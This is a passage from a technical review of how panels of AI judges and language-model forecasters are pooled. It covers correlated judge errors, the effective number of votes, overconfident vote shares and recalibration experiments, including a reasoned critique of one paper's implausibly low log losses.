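| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row shows a simulated majority vote among judges who have the same individual error patterns but err independently. On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one and about the same as its own best member. On the other three tasks, the best member beat the panel, although a team would need labels to identify that judge.

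All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature barely changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. More sophisticated voting rules didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels by assuming conditional independence. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction on any task. A third rule, which weighted judges using the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that assuming conditional independence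 can also produce miscalibrated probabilities when judges share failure modes.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose k judges all have error rate e and every pair has error correlation r. The fraction of judges who are wrong then varies from item to item with variance e(1 − e)(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent judges, the variance would be e(1 − e)/n. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two equal:

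n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges and r = 0.391, this is 9/4.13 = 2.18. Five such judges already count as 1.95, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r = 2.56. (Lichtendahl and colleagues' formula for correlated evidence has the same form.)

Kohli's pairs of judges had correlations ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix give a check that doesn't assume equal correlations. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the judges' variation follows one pattern of shared errors, and (Σλ)² / Σλ² counts the patterns, from 1 if a single pattern accounts for all the variation to k if the judges are uncorrelated. Li, Yu and Li (2026) point out in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that this count equals k / (1 + (k − 1)q), where q is the mean of the squared correlations. Since q can't be smaller than the square of the mean correlation, the count for Kohli's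 MNLI panel is at most 4.05, so more than half of the nine votes are still redundant. This limit is higher than the first formula's 2.18 because the count measures the variety of the judges' errors, while the first formula measures how much error remains after averaging.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 32 judges on the same three language-inference tasks and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also estimated that 2.3 randomly drawn human labels on MNLI, and 3.4 to 3.8 on the other two tasks, would match the distribution of human opinion as closely as the panel's vote shares did. A panel's effective size therefore depends on the task and on how it is measured.

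Another source of evidence can improve a panel's accuracy even when the effective number of votes is low. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven judges assessed whether computer programs were correct. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a partial test of the program left the effective number of votes unchanged, within the margin of error, but raised the panel's accuracy by 1.8 points. The whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, since changing one vote can't reverse a wider majority.

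The formula also uses only pairwise correlations, which can't determine how often an entire panel is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The comparison is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but the gap grew with the number of models.

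### When vote shares are overconfident

A team might use the share of judges voting "misuse" as a probability of misuse. The deviation identity shows whether that share is overconfident on a two-way task. Each vote is a probability of 0 or 1, so it implies an expected Brier score of zero, and a judge's deviation is simply its error rate e. Two judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share 2e(1 − e)(1 − r) of cases. This gives

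2D = 2(1 − 1/k)e(1 − e)(1 − r).

Subtracting 2D from e leaves

deviation = e[1 − 2(1 − 1/k)(1 − e)(1 − r)].

The vote share is therefore overconfident on net when 2(1 − 1/k)(1 − e)(1 − r) is below 1. The table gives the error correlation above which this happens.

| Error rate of each judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
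| 20% | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 30% | Always overconfident if r ≥ 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

At the correlations Kohli measured, three judges are overconfident at every error rate in the table. Nine judges can fall on either side.

On AlphaNLI, with nine judges and a correlation of 0.328, the vote share is overconfident if the judges' average error rate is above 16%. The best judge's error rate was 8.8%, and the average can be estimated from Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, which was 0.577. If both answers were about equally common, two judges disagreed on 21% of items, and the judges' average error rate was close to 20%. The deviation is then about +0.008, small enough that differences between the judges' error rates, which the formula ignores, could reverse its sign.

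RewardBench gives a clearer answer. At a correlation of 0.440 the expression is 0.996 × (1 − e), which is below 1 at any error rate, so the vote share is overconfident. (Kohli's confidence interval for the effective votes extends up to 2.20, and at that value the conclusion needs an error rate above 8%.)

A net figure can hide opposite errors at different vote splits, so it helps to compare each vote share with the panel's accuracy at that share. Kohli grouped the MNLI items by the entropy of the nine votes, and each of the most common entropy values corresponds to one split.

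| Split | Share for the winning answer | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 1.00 | 319 | 91% |
| 8–1 | 0.89 | 178 | 79% |
| 7–2 | 0.78 | 132 | 63% |
| 6–3 | 0.67 | 144 | 65% |
| 5–4 | 0.56 | 116 | 47% |

MNLI has three possible answers, so the two-way formula doesn't apply, but the vote share still overstates how often the majority is right at every split. When the seven judges on Shu's two-way panel split four to three, however, the majority was right 62% of the time, slightly more than its 57% vote share. A recalibration map fitted to the MNLI panel would have lowered those scores, which were already too low.

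### Agreeing on right answers and on wrong ones

Judges who are usually right will usually agree, and that agreement is harmless. Two judges who each have a 10% error rate and err independently agree on 82% of cases with two possible answers, and only 1.2% of those agreements are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they agree on 89% of cases, but 5.1% of those agreements are wrong. The share of agreements that are wrong quadruples while overall agreement rises only slightly, so a team that monitors only how often its judges agree could easily miss the correlated errors.

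Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. This rate is

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the models' error rates on false claims. The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second comes from their correlation. A pair with less correlated errors can therefore still share more of them, if its members are less accurate.

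They also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. Each model separately judges two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives only a minimum for shared errors, because without labels, two models that accept only the false claim look the same as two that accept only the true one.

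### What predicts shared errors

The largest study of the question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two sets of multiple-choice results. One covered 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and the other 71 models from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. To set aside harmless agreement, it counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where it would give 33%. (This measure is no use on a two-way task, because two judges who are both wrong always agree.)

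Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to this rate. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation above the average accuracy had a rate 13.5 points higher than two average models. More capable judges make fewer errors, but their remaining errors are more alike.

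Later studies mostly agree that a shared developer matters, though often not by much.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, four easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The figures are average error correlations. Chen's are in the same range as Kohli's, although they come from 15 models that include newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is largest in *SynthAVE* (2026), probably because some of the 21 judge configurations it used to check product data differed only in their prompt. Its panel was worth 2.6 effective votes but still beat every individual judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect when 15 small models estimated numerical quantities.

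Choosing judges from different developers is a weak safeguard against shared errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activations, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

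Selecting judges by their measured errors seems to work better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate of 32 judges and replaced at most two judges in each. The removed judges ranked in the top six and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points because the strong judges had largely duplicated one another.

### Hard questions and doubtful labels

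Even judges that answer independently can have correlated errors, because they tend to fail on the same hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They fitted a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability. Accounting for these removed most of the correlation, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

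They don't conclude that the models err independently, because they estimated the questions' difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the remaining correlation was close to noise, and it reappeared as they added other developers' models. On Hugging Face, which has a more varied set of models, they found two clusters that matched the models' origins rather than their strengths in particular subjects. They take this as evidence of real dependence there but leave the question open for Helm. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any correlation, so the data can't show whether the models err independently without an assumption about what counts as difficulty.

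Kohli's human labels provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the judges. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100. The draws for a given item are independent, so only the item's ambiguity can correlate their errors. The simulated panels were worth 5.8 votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which implies error correlations of 0.08 and 0.16. By this comparison, the ambiguity people experience accounts for about a fifth of the judges' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI. Some items may be hard for language models but easy for people.

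All nine judges chose the same wrong label on about 29 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If they had guessed at random on every item, this would have happened on only about 0.1 items, so guessing on hard items can't explain the unanimous errors. Something about those items drew the judges to the same wrong answer.

In some cases the panel's answer may have been defensible. On the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, whether or not they chose the same label, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that on 8.9% of 1,500 questions about images, all the models tested gave the same answer, which differed from the official one. It treats these only as candidates for relabelling, because models often share wrong answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026)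 found preference items with no clear best answer, and others where the official choice met a surface constraint but the rejected response better matched the prompt's intent. So even with RewardBench's fixed labels, some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge shared errors when grading against a rubric. Its data could not show whether these errors came from shared training, unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

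A vote share of 0.9 needs the same correction whether the judges' errors are correlated because the cases are difficult or because the judges share mistakes, since the deviation identity uses the error correlation on the cases being scored, whatever its cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because new judges won't help with questions that every available model finds hard. Doubtful labels are a more serious problem for calibration, because if the judges are right and the labels are wrong, a map fitted to those labels will lower scores that were already correct.

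## Recalibration experiments on panels of AI judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, May 2026) reported fitting recalibration maps to panels of 38 to 174 AI judges. It advised teams with labelled cases to recalibrate the whole panel instead of keeping only the few most accurate judges. The recalibrated probabilities were almost perfect, which is suspicious because the verdicts behind them were wrong on up to 30% of items.

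### Summing log-odds across 38 judges

The judges had to pick the better of two answers. There were 38 judges on JudgeBench, 104 on RewardBench, 174 on RewardBench 2 and 53 on LLMBar. Many were reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. Each benchmark was repeatedly split in half at random, with one half used for fitting and the other for testing.

Its two most relevant pooling rules here are the vote share and a weighted sum of the votes. In the sum, each vote has weight ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the judge's accuracy on the labelled half. The sum gives the correct log odds if the judges are conditionally independent and both answers are equally likely to be right.

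| Pooled score | Accuracy before recalibration | Log loss, none | Log loss, temperature scaling | Log loss, beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, vote share | 70.4% | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.023 |
| JudgeBench, summed log-odds | 73.9% | 1.231 | 0.545 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench, vote share | 90.2% | 0.348 | 0.263 | 0.020 |
| RewardBench, summed log-odds | 93.6% | 0.415 | 0.229 | 0.006 |

(The temperature-scaling results for summed log-odds come from a nearly identical variant that allows for uncertainty in each judge's accuracy.)

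On JudgeBench, summing log odds gave better verdicts than the vote share but much worse probabilities. The summed log odds had a log loss of 1.23, well above the 0.69 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Suppose 38 judges are each right 65% of the time and split 24 to 14. Each vote contributes 0.62 to the log odds, so a lead of ten votes gives 6.2, or a probability of 99.8%, while the vote share is 63%. If the majority is wrong, the log loss is 6.2 for the sum and 1.0 for the vote share. If majorities like this one are right 74% of the time, the average log loss is 1.6 for the sum and 0.6 for the vote share.

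Summing counts the tenth extra vote as new evidence, though it may only repeat a mistake the other judges also made. On JudgeBench, nearly all of the 1.23 loss must come from the 26% of items with wrong verdicts. The average loss on those items is therefore about 4.7, which corresponds to a probability of around 1% for the right answer.

Temperature scaling fixed most of this by shrinking the log odds, and the sum then did slightly better than the vote share on both benchmarks.

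### Losses that are too low

Before recalibration, using only the most accurate judges helped. On JudgeBench, summing the log-odds of the top three judges gave 80.3% accuracy and a log loss of 0.50, against 73.9% and 1.22 for the full panel. After beta calibration, the full panel of 38 judges had the lower log loss, 0.016 against 0.019 for either the top three or the top five. On RewardBench 2, the full panel's loss was 0.006 and the top five's was 0.013. This reversal is the paper's main evidence for keeping every judge.

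A log loss of 0.016 is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 74%. Each wrong verdict adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total loss, so with an average of 0.016, at most 2.3% of verdicts can be wrong. The paper does report that beta calibration raised accuracy on JudgeBench to 100%, even when the only input was the vote share. A map that never decreases can do that only if some threshold other than one half separates the two classes almost perfectly, or if nearly all the labels are the same.

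The paper's results suggest that all the labels were identical. Its reliability diagrams use 15 bins from 0 to 1, and after beta calibration the full panel's probabilities fall only in the three bins above 0.8. The panel therefore predicted a label of 1 for every item, and if all those predictions were right, every label was 1.

Isotonic regression's log loss also suggests that the labels were identical. It was 0.001 on all four benchmarks, which is the loss from assigning 99.9% to the correct label every time. The paper attributes this to memorizing the fitting cases. But isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, so it can't memorize the labels when positive and negative cases overlap in score. With identical labels, it outputs the highest probability the software allows.

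The scoring method could explain this. According to the appendix, the judges added to the original benchmarks saw the two answers in random order, and each verdict was scored as correct if it matched the side with the right answer. If the vote matrix stores those scores, a 1 means "chose the right answer" rather than "chose answer A", and the matching label is 1 for every item. A map can then reach a loss near zero by ignoring the judges and always predicting a probability near 1. The paper's check with random labels, which gave losses of 0.70 to 0.75, doesn't rule this out, because it replaced the labels in question with coin flips.

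Checking the label column in the code would settle the matter. Until then, the beta-calibrated losses and the comparisons based on them, including the claim that about 30 labels are enough, shouldn't count as evidence for keeping weak judges. The raw and temperature-scaled losses are more reliable because the pooling rules and temperature scaling treat the two answers alike, so swapping the answers changes the score and the label together and leaves the loss the same.

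These figures also show whether the vote shares were overconfident or underconfident. If every label is 1, the reported ECE is the average share of judges who voted for the wrong answer, 37.2% on JudgeBench and 26.9% on RewardBench. Combining these with the Brier scores of 0.193 and 0.099 gives deviations of +0.014 for JudgeBench and −0.071 for RewardBench. The JudgeBench vote share was close to balanced, while the RewardBench one was clearly underconfident and needed extremizing. Yet the log-odds summed from the same RewardBench votes were overconfident and needed anti-extremizing. Kohli's nine judges produced an overconfident vote share on RewardBench, so the direction of the correction depends on both the panel and the pooling rule.

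### Seven judges and mixed labels

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) reports a more believable test on two of the same benchmarks. The test used seven judges, six of them small open models, and added a set of human votes from the Arena website, where people compare two chatbots' answers. The labels did vary in this test. On LLMBar, for example, the recalibrated probabilities had a correlation of 0.52 with the labels, which would be undefined if the labels were constant.

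The table shows Brier scores on held-out cases, after fitting on 800 labels for RewardBench, 300 for LLMBar and 400 for Arena.

| Method | RewardBench | LLMBar | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| Average vote, then isotonic regression | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy, then isotonic regression | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.229 |
| Logistic stacking | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.228 |
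| Separate probability for every vote pattern | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.245 |

On RewardBench, recalibrating the plain average works about as well as any other method. On LLMBar it barely helps, and the result scores close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would get. The judges there differ too much in quality, and averaging removes the information about which judge cast which vote, so no recalibration map can use it. Weighting the votes recovers much of that information.

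The last method, the pattern table, estimates a probability for each combination of verdicts, so it could in principle learn any interaction between judges. But seven judges who can each answer A, B or "tie" have 2,187 possible combinations, and with a few hundred labels, most combinations have no examples. Zhu and colleagues found that simpler methods had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. The pattern table had the lower error on artificial data in which the label depended jointly on six judges' votes. Its error there fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew.

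The best log loss on LLMBar was about 0.56, with 72% accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* reports a log loss of 0.011 for its 53 judges on the same benchmark. A larger and stronger panel should do better, but a fiftyfold difference is implausible.

Zhu and colleagues found some support for keeping weak judges. When they used a validation set to choose the number of judges, the simpler methods never did better than with all seven. The Brier scores with the chosen number and with all seven were 0.0225 and 0.0218 on RewardBench, 0.1857 for both on LLMBar, and 0.2324 and 0.2316 on Arena. With the pattern table, dropping judges helped every time. A weak judge seems to do harm when it triples the number of patterns, but not when it adds only one parameter to the fit.

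Their results also show that recalibration can easily fail with few labels. On Arena, they fitted maps to 50, 100 and 200 labels and picked the method with the best Brier score on validation data. The resulting log losses were 0.697, 0.697 and 0.702, all slightly worse than always predicting 50%. Picking the method by log loss instead gave log losses of 0.67 to 0.68.

### Better probabilities without better verdicts

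Adding a judge to a panel can improve the panel's probabilities without changing a single verdict. Suppose a panel is right on 70% of the cases where it reports 0.7. A weak judge agrees with the panel on two-thirds of these cases, and the panel is right on 75% of those. On the other third, the panel is right on 60%. The verdicts stay the same, so accuracy is still 70%, but replacing 0.7 with 0.75 and 0.60 lowers the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.205. Large panels may therefore still be useful, even though Kohli found that better voting rules recovered little of the accuracy that nine judges lost to shared errors.

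Even a judge that is usually wrong can help in this way if its errors are consistent enough for a map to learn. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves more generally that adding a judge's vote can't worsen the best achievable log loss or Brier score. The proof doesn't require the judges to be independent, and the suspected labelling problem doesn't affect it. But it assumes that the team knows the true probability for every pattern of votes, which a few hundred labels can't provide.

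The two papers still conflict over how accurate a large panel can become. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* also proves that a panel's error rate falls to zero as it adds judges with some skill, but only if the judges are conditionally independent. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong. A recalibration map can lower the probability assigned to unanimous votes, but no function of the votes can distinguish the items the judges unanimously got wrong from those they all got right.

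### Learning reliability without labels

When labels are unavailable, a team can look for signs of reliability in the judgments themselves. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a strength s and makes the probability that one answer beats another depend on the difference in strength. Fitting it to several judges' probabilities is equivalent to averaging the probabilities first, so every judge counts equally. Their method, BT-sigma, adds a parameter σₖ for each judge k:

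P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)).

The fit estimates all the strengths and σ values together from the judges' comparisons. A judge whose probabilities closely follow the common ranking gets a smaller σ and more influence than one whose probabilities stay near 0.5 or contradict the ranking.

Qian and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on summaries (SummEval) and chatbot replies (Topical-Chat). The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four aspects of quality, including coherence.

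| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged win probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal judges | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| The same, after temperature scaling with human labels | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a single ranking, and modelling reliability adds about 0.01. Still, BT-sigma did slightly better than temperature scaling, even though the temperatures were fitted to the test data.

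BT-sigma, which Qian and colleagues describe as unsupervised calibration, can't make probabilities calibrated in the sense used here. Doubling every strength and every σ leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged, so the comparisons show which judges are sharper than others but not how often people would prefer an answer with a given lead in strength. Estimating that frequency requires labels, and the experiments measured only ranking.

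Consistency is also an imperfect guide to quality. On SummEval, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.90 with a measure of how rarely a judge's preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Its correlation with the judge's agreement with human scores was 0.72. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces such a cycle, and if most of the panel shares that preference, BT-sigma will give it more weight.

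### Separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the judges' scores as depending on both true quality and confounders, such as a bias toward long answers, that influence several judges at once. For continuous scores, the method splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into two parts. One part has few nonzero entries and describes links between particular judges. The other contains a few patterns that span the whole panel and represent quality and the confounders.

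The mathematics doesn't identify which pattern reflects quality, so Zhao and colleagues take the strongest one. They reason that quality should affect all judges, while a confounder is usually weaker or limited to some of them. If length affects every judge's scores more than quality does, the method will treat length as quality. They suggest using a small set of human-rated answers as a safeguard. Across 12 benchmarks, they report reducing aggregation error by up to 26.8%.

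For yes/no votes, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* derives the correct log odds when pairs of judges influence each other's votes statistically:

log odds = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ.

Here Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over pairs of judges. If the dependence between judges is the same for positive and negative cases, the pair terms vanish and a weighted vote is enough, although the weights must allow for the dependence. If the dependence differs, agreement between judges is itself evidence about the label.

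Suppose seven judges each vote yes half the time, whatever the label, but they always vote alike on positive cases and independently on negative ones. A single vote therefore carries no information about the label. A unanimous panel almost certainly has a positive case, even if all seven vote no, because unanimity happens by chance on only 1.6% of negative cases. A rule that assumes conditional independence gets no information from these votes, and an increasing map fitted to the vote share can't capture the full pattern, since both very low and very high shares indicate a positive case.

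Real judges are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern. In the paper's milder version, each judge has some individual skill, but the whole panel sometimes agrees on the wrong answer. As judges are added, the rule that assumes they are independent assigns higher probabilities to those wrong answers.

### Judges that approve too readily

Some judges make most of their mistakes in one direction. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The judges tended to accept invalid feedback, so a majority vote overstated the feedback's quality.

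One remedy was to reject feedback if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. This amounts to raising the threshold on the approval share from one half to just above 10/14, or 71%. With this rule, the largest error in the estimated quality of any model's feedback was 2.8 percentage points. A regression that corrected for the judges' biases reduced this to 1.2 points, but it needed five datasets with human labels, which took about 200 hours to produce.

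When the goal is only to estimate how often outputs are valid, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 may be enough. If a judge approves a fraction t of valid outputs and f of invalid ones, then

share valid = (share approved − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge approves 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones. If it approves 90% of a model's outputs, 71% are valid. The formula corrects the estimated share of valid outputs but doesn't identify the invalid ones. Each output the judge approves has a 76% chance of being valid, and the team needs further evidence to learn more about a particular output.

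### What goes into the pool

The recalibration maps in these experiments had to correct the judges' individual errors as well as those from pooling. Tian and colleagues found that single judges are often overconfident. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* reports that when the order of the two answers in JudgeBench was reversed, language-model judges kept their preference only 40% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, while reward models kept theirs at least 99% of the time.

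The wording of the prompt also affects the verdicts. When Zhu and colleagues asked four judges for a single letter instead of a structured verdict, a third of the individual verdicts on LLMBar changed. The pooled Brier score rose by only 0.003 to 0.008, because they refitted the pool for each prompt. A team that changed its prompt but kept the old recalibration map wouldn't have that protection.

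One way to improve the inputs is to estimate each judge's confidence from the model's internal activations rather than from what it writes. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu and colleagues (2025) train a linear probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to predict whether the judge is right. The training minimizes the Brier score, which rewards calibration directly. Even if such probes calibrated every judge on a panel, Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem implies that the team would still need a second map to recalibrate their average.

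### When the label is a preference

On Arena, the best simple methods in Zhu and colleagues' experiment agreed with only 63% of human votes and had a log loss of 0.665. These results are worse than those on RewardBench, but they may be close to the best possible. Suppose two answers are so similar that only 60% of people prefer the first. A judge that always picks the first will disagree with 40% of votes, and a judge that correctly reports a probability of 0.6 will still have an average log loss of 0.673.

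*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that agreement rates can make a judge look worse simply because a benchmark contains many pairs of answers that are close in quality. People disagree with one another on such pairs, so a judge's disagreement with one person reveals little about the judge. The same disagreement is much stronger evidence of an error when the gap in quality is wide, but agreement rates weight both kinds of pair equally.

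For such labels, a calibrated 0.6 means that 60% of comparable votes go to that answer, not that it has a 60% chance of being better. The distinction matters most when the voters share the judges' biases. If people on Arena favour longer answers, a map fitted to their votes will preserve that preference. Removing the effect of length, as Zhao and colleagues aim to do, could then make the pool worse calibrated to the votes but bring it closer to the quality that a developer wants to measure.

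## Recalibration experiments on language-model forecasters

Among AI systems, language models that forecast real events offer the closest test of Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem. The models already output probabilities, the events eventually happen or don't, and human forecasters have often answered the same questions.

### Ten runs of one model

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of OpenAI's o3 model each search the news and estimate the probability of an event. The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that also has forecasts from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

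| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run of o3 | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, recalibrated with a slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average, map fitted on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Average, map fitted on an older set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

Recalibration therefore gained more than averaging did (0.0064 against 0.0042). Alur and colleagues call their correction Platt scaling, but it has no intercept, so it is what earlier sections called temperature scaling. To avoid overfitting, they fixed the slope in advance at √3 (about 1.73), a value from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden. This slope turns a forecast of 0.7 into 0.81. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27.

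The full system also includes a supervisor, another model that looks for disagreements among the runs and searches for evidence to settle them. Before any recalibration, the supervisor lowered the Brier score to 0.1125. The paper reports 0.1076 both for the recalibrated average and for the full system, so part of the 0.0064 improvement may come from the supervisor. But applying the same slope to the average of the ten runs' log odds, without the supervisor, gave 0.1085, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on it.

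### Hedging or pooling

Alur and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to hedging, which means keeping forecasts too close to 0.5. In one example, they asked o3 whether a swimming world record would last another month. In its reasoning, o3 put the chance of the record lasting any given week above 99%, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The record lasted, but that outcome fits a forecast of 97% about as well as one of 99%, so examples like this can't establish hedging. Averaging is another possible explanation, since the theorem implies that the average of ten calibrated runs would also be underconfident.

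Most of the correction seems to offset underconfidence that each run already had, rather than underconfidence caused by pooling. The disagreement term D is about 0.0042, estimated from the gap in Brier score between a single run and the average. Another random selection of single runs scored 0.1199, which would make D 0.0059. Alur and colleagues don't report how widely the averages varied. If the averages had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the runs were calibrated, the slope formula would give at most 1.09, and the best straight-line correction would lower the Brier score by less than 0.001. With a standard deviation of only 0.15, the gain would still be below 0.002. A curve could gain somewhat more than a line, but probably not enough to reach the correction's actual gain of 0.0064.

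One could test this directly by fitting the slope to single runs, then to averages of two, five and ten runs. If hedging is the cause, the slope should already be close to 2 for a single run and rise only slightly with averaging. If pooling is the cause, the slope should start near 1 and climb as more runs are averaged. Alur and colleagues report no slope for single runs, but they collected 50 forecasts per question on another set of questions, which is enough to make the comparison.

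Leaked outcomes could also produce a steep slope. A model that finds the result on a recently updated web page but gives it a probability of only 0.9 will always be right, so its forecasts will look underconfident. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained leaks. Removing every response their leak detector flagged changed the Brier score by only 0.0002, so leaks probably had little effect on the slope.

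The best slope for the superforecasters' median was almost the same, 1.72, though perhaps for a different reason. The median combined about eight people per question, who may well have known different things, so pooling could be a larger part of the explanation. The best slope also helped the superforecasters less, lowering their score by at most 0.0034.

### Forecasts that are too confident

Other language models are overconfident and need the opposite correction. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) found this in several models' probabilities for 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The paper compared averaging repeated answers with Platt scaling a single answer.

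| Model | Answers averaged | ECE, one answer | ECE, average | ECE, one answer after Platt scaling | Brier gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Averaging barely helped Claude's calibration because its answers were so similar. The last column roughly estimates D, and averaging lowers the deviation, the earlier measure of overconfidence, by 2D, which is only about 0.006 for Claude. More answers wouldn't help much either, because D grows in proportion to (k − 1)/k, so three answers provide two-thirds of the largest possible reduction. Dai and colleagues didn't recalibrate the averages, so we can't tell from their results whether combining averaging with recalibration would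 have worked best.

Their own method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, is a small language model that takes both the question and the initial forecast, so unlike an ordinary recalibration map, it can correct forecasts of 0.7 on two questions differently. It learns from outcomes and the spread of human forecasts, and outputs a distribution over the event's probability, whose mean is the corrected forecast. On Claude's forecasts, it lowered the ECE to 0.027 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling.

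The average human forecast on these questions had a worse ECE (0.055) than Claude's after Platt scaling, but a far better Brier score (0.061). The people were much better at telling which events would happen, which ECE doesn't measure.

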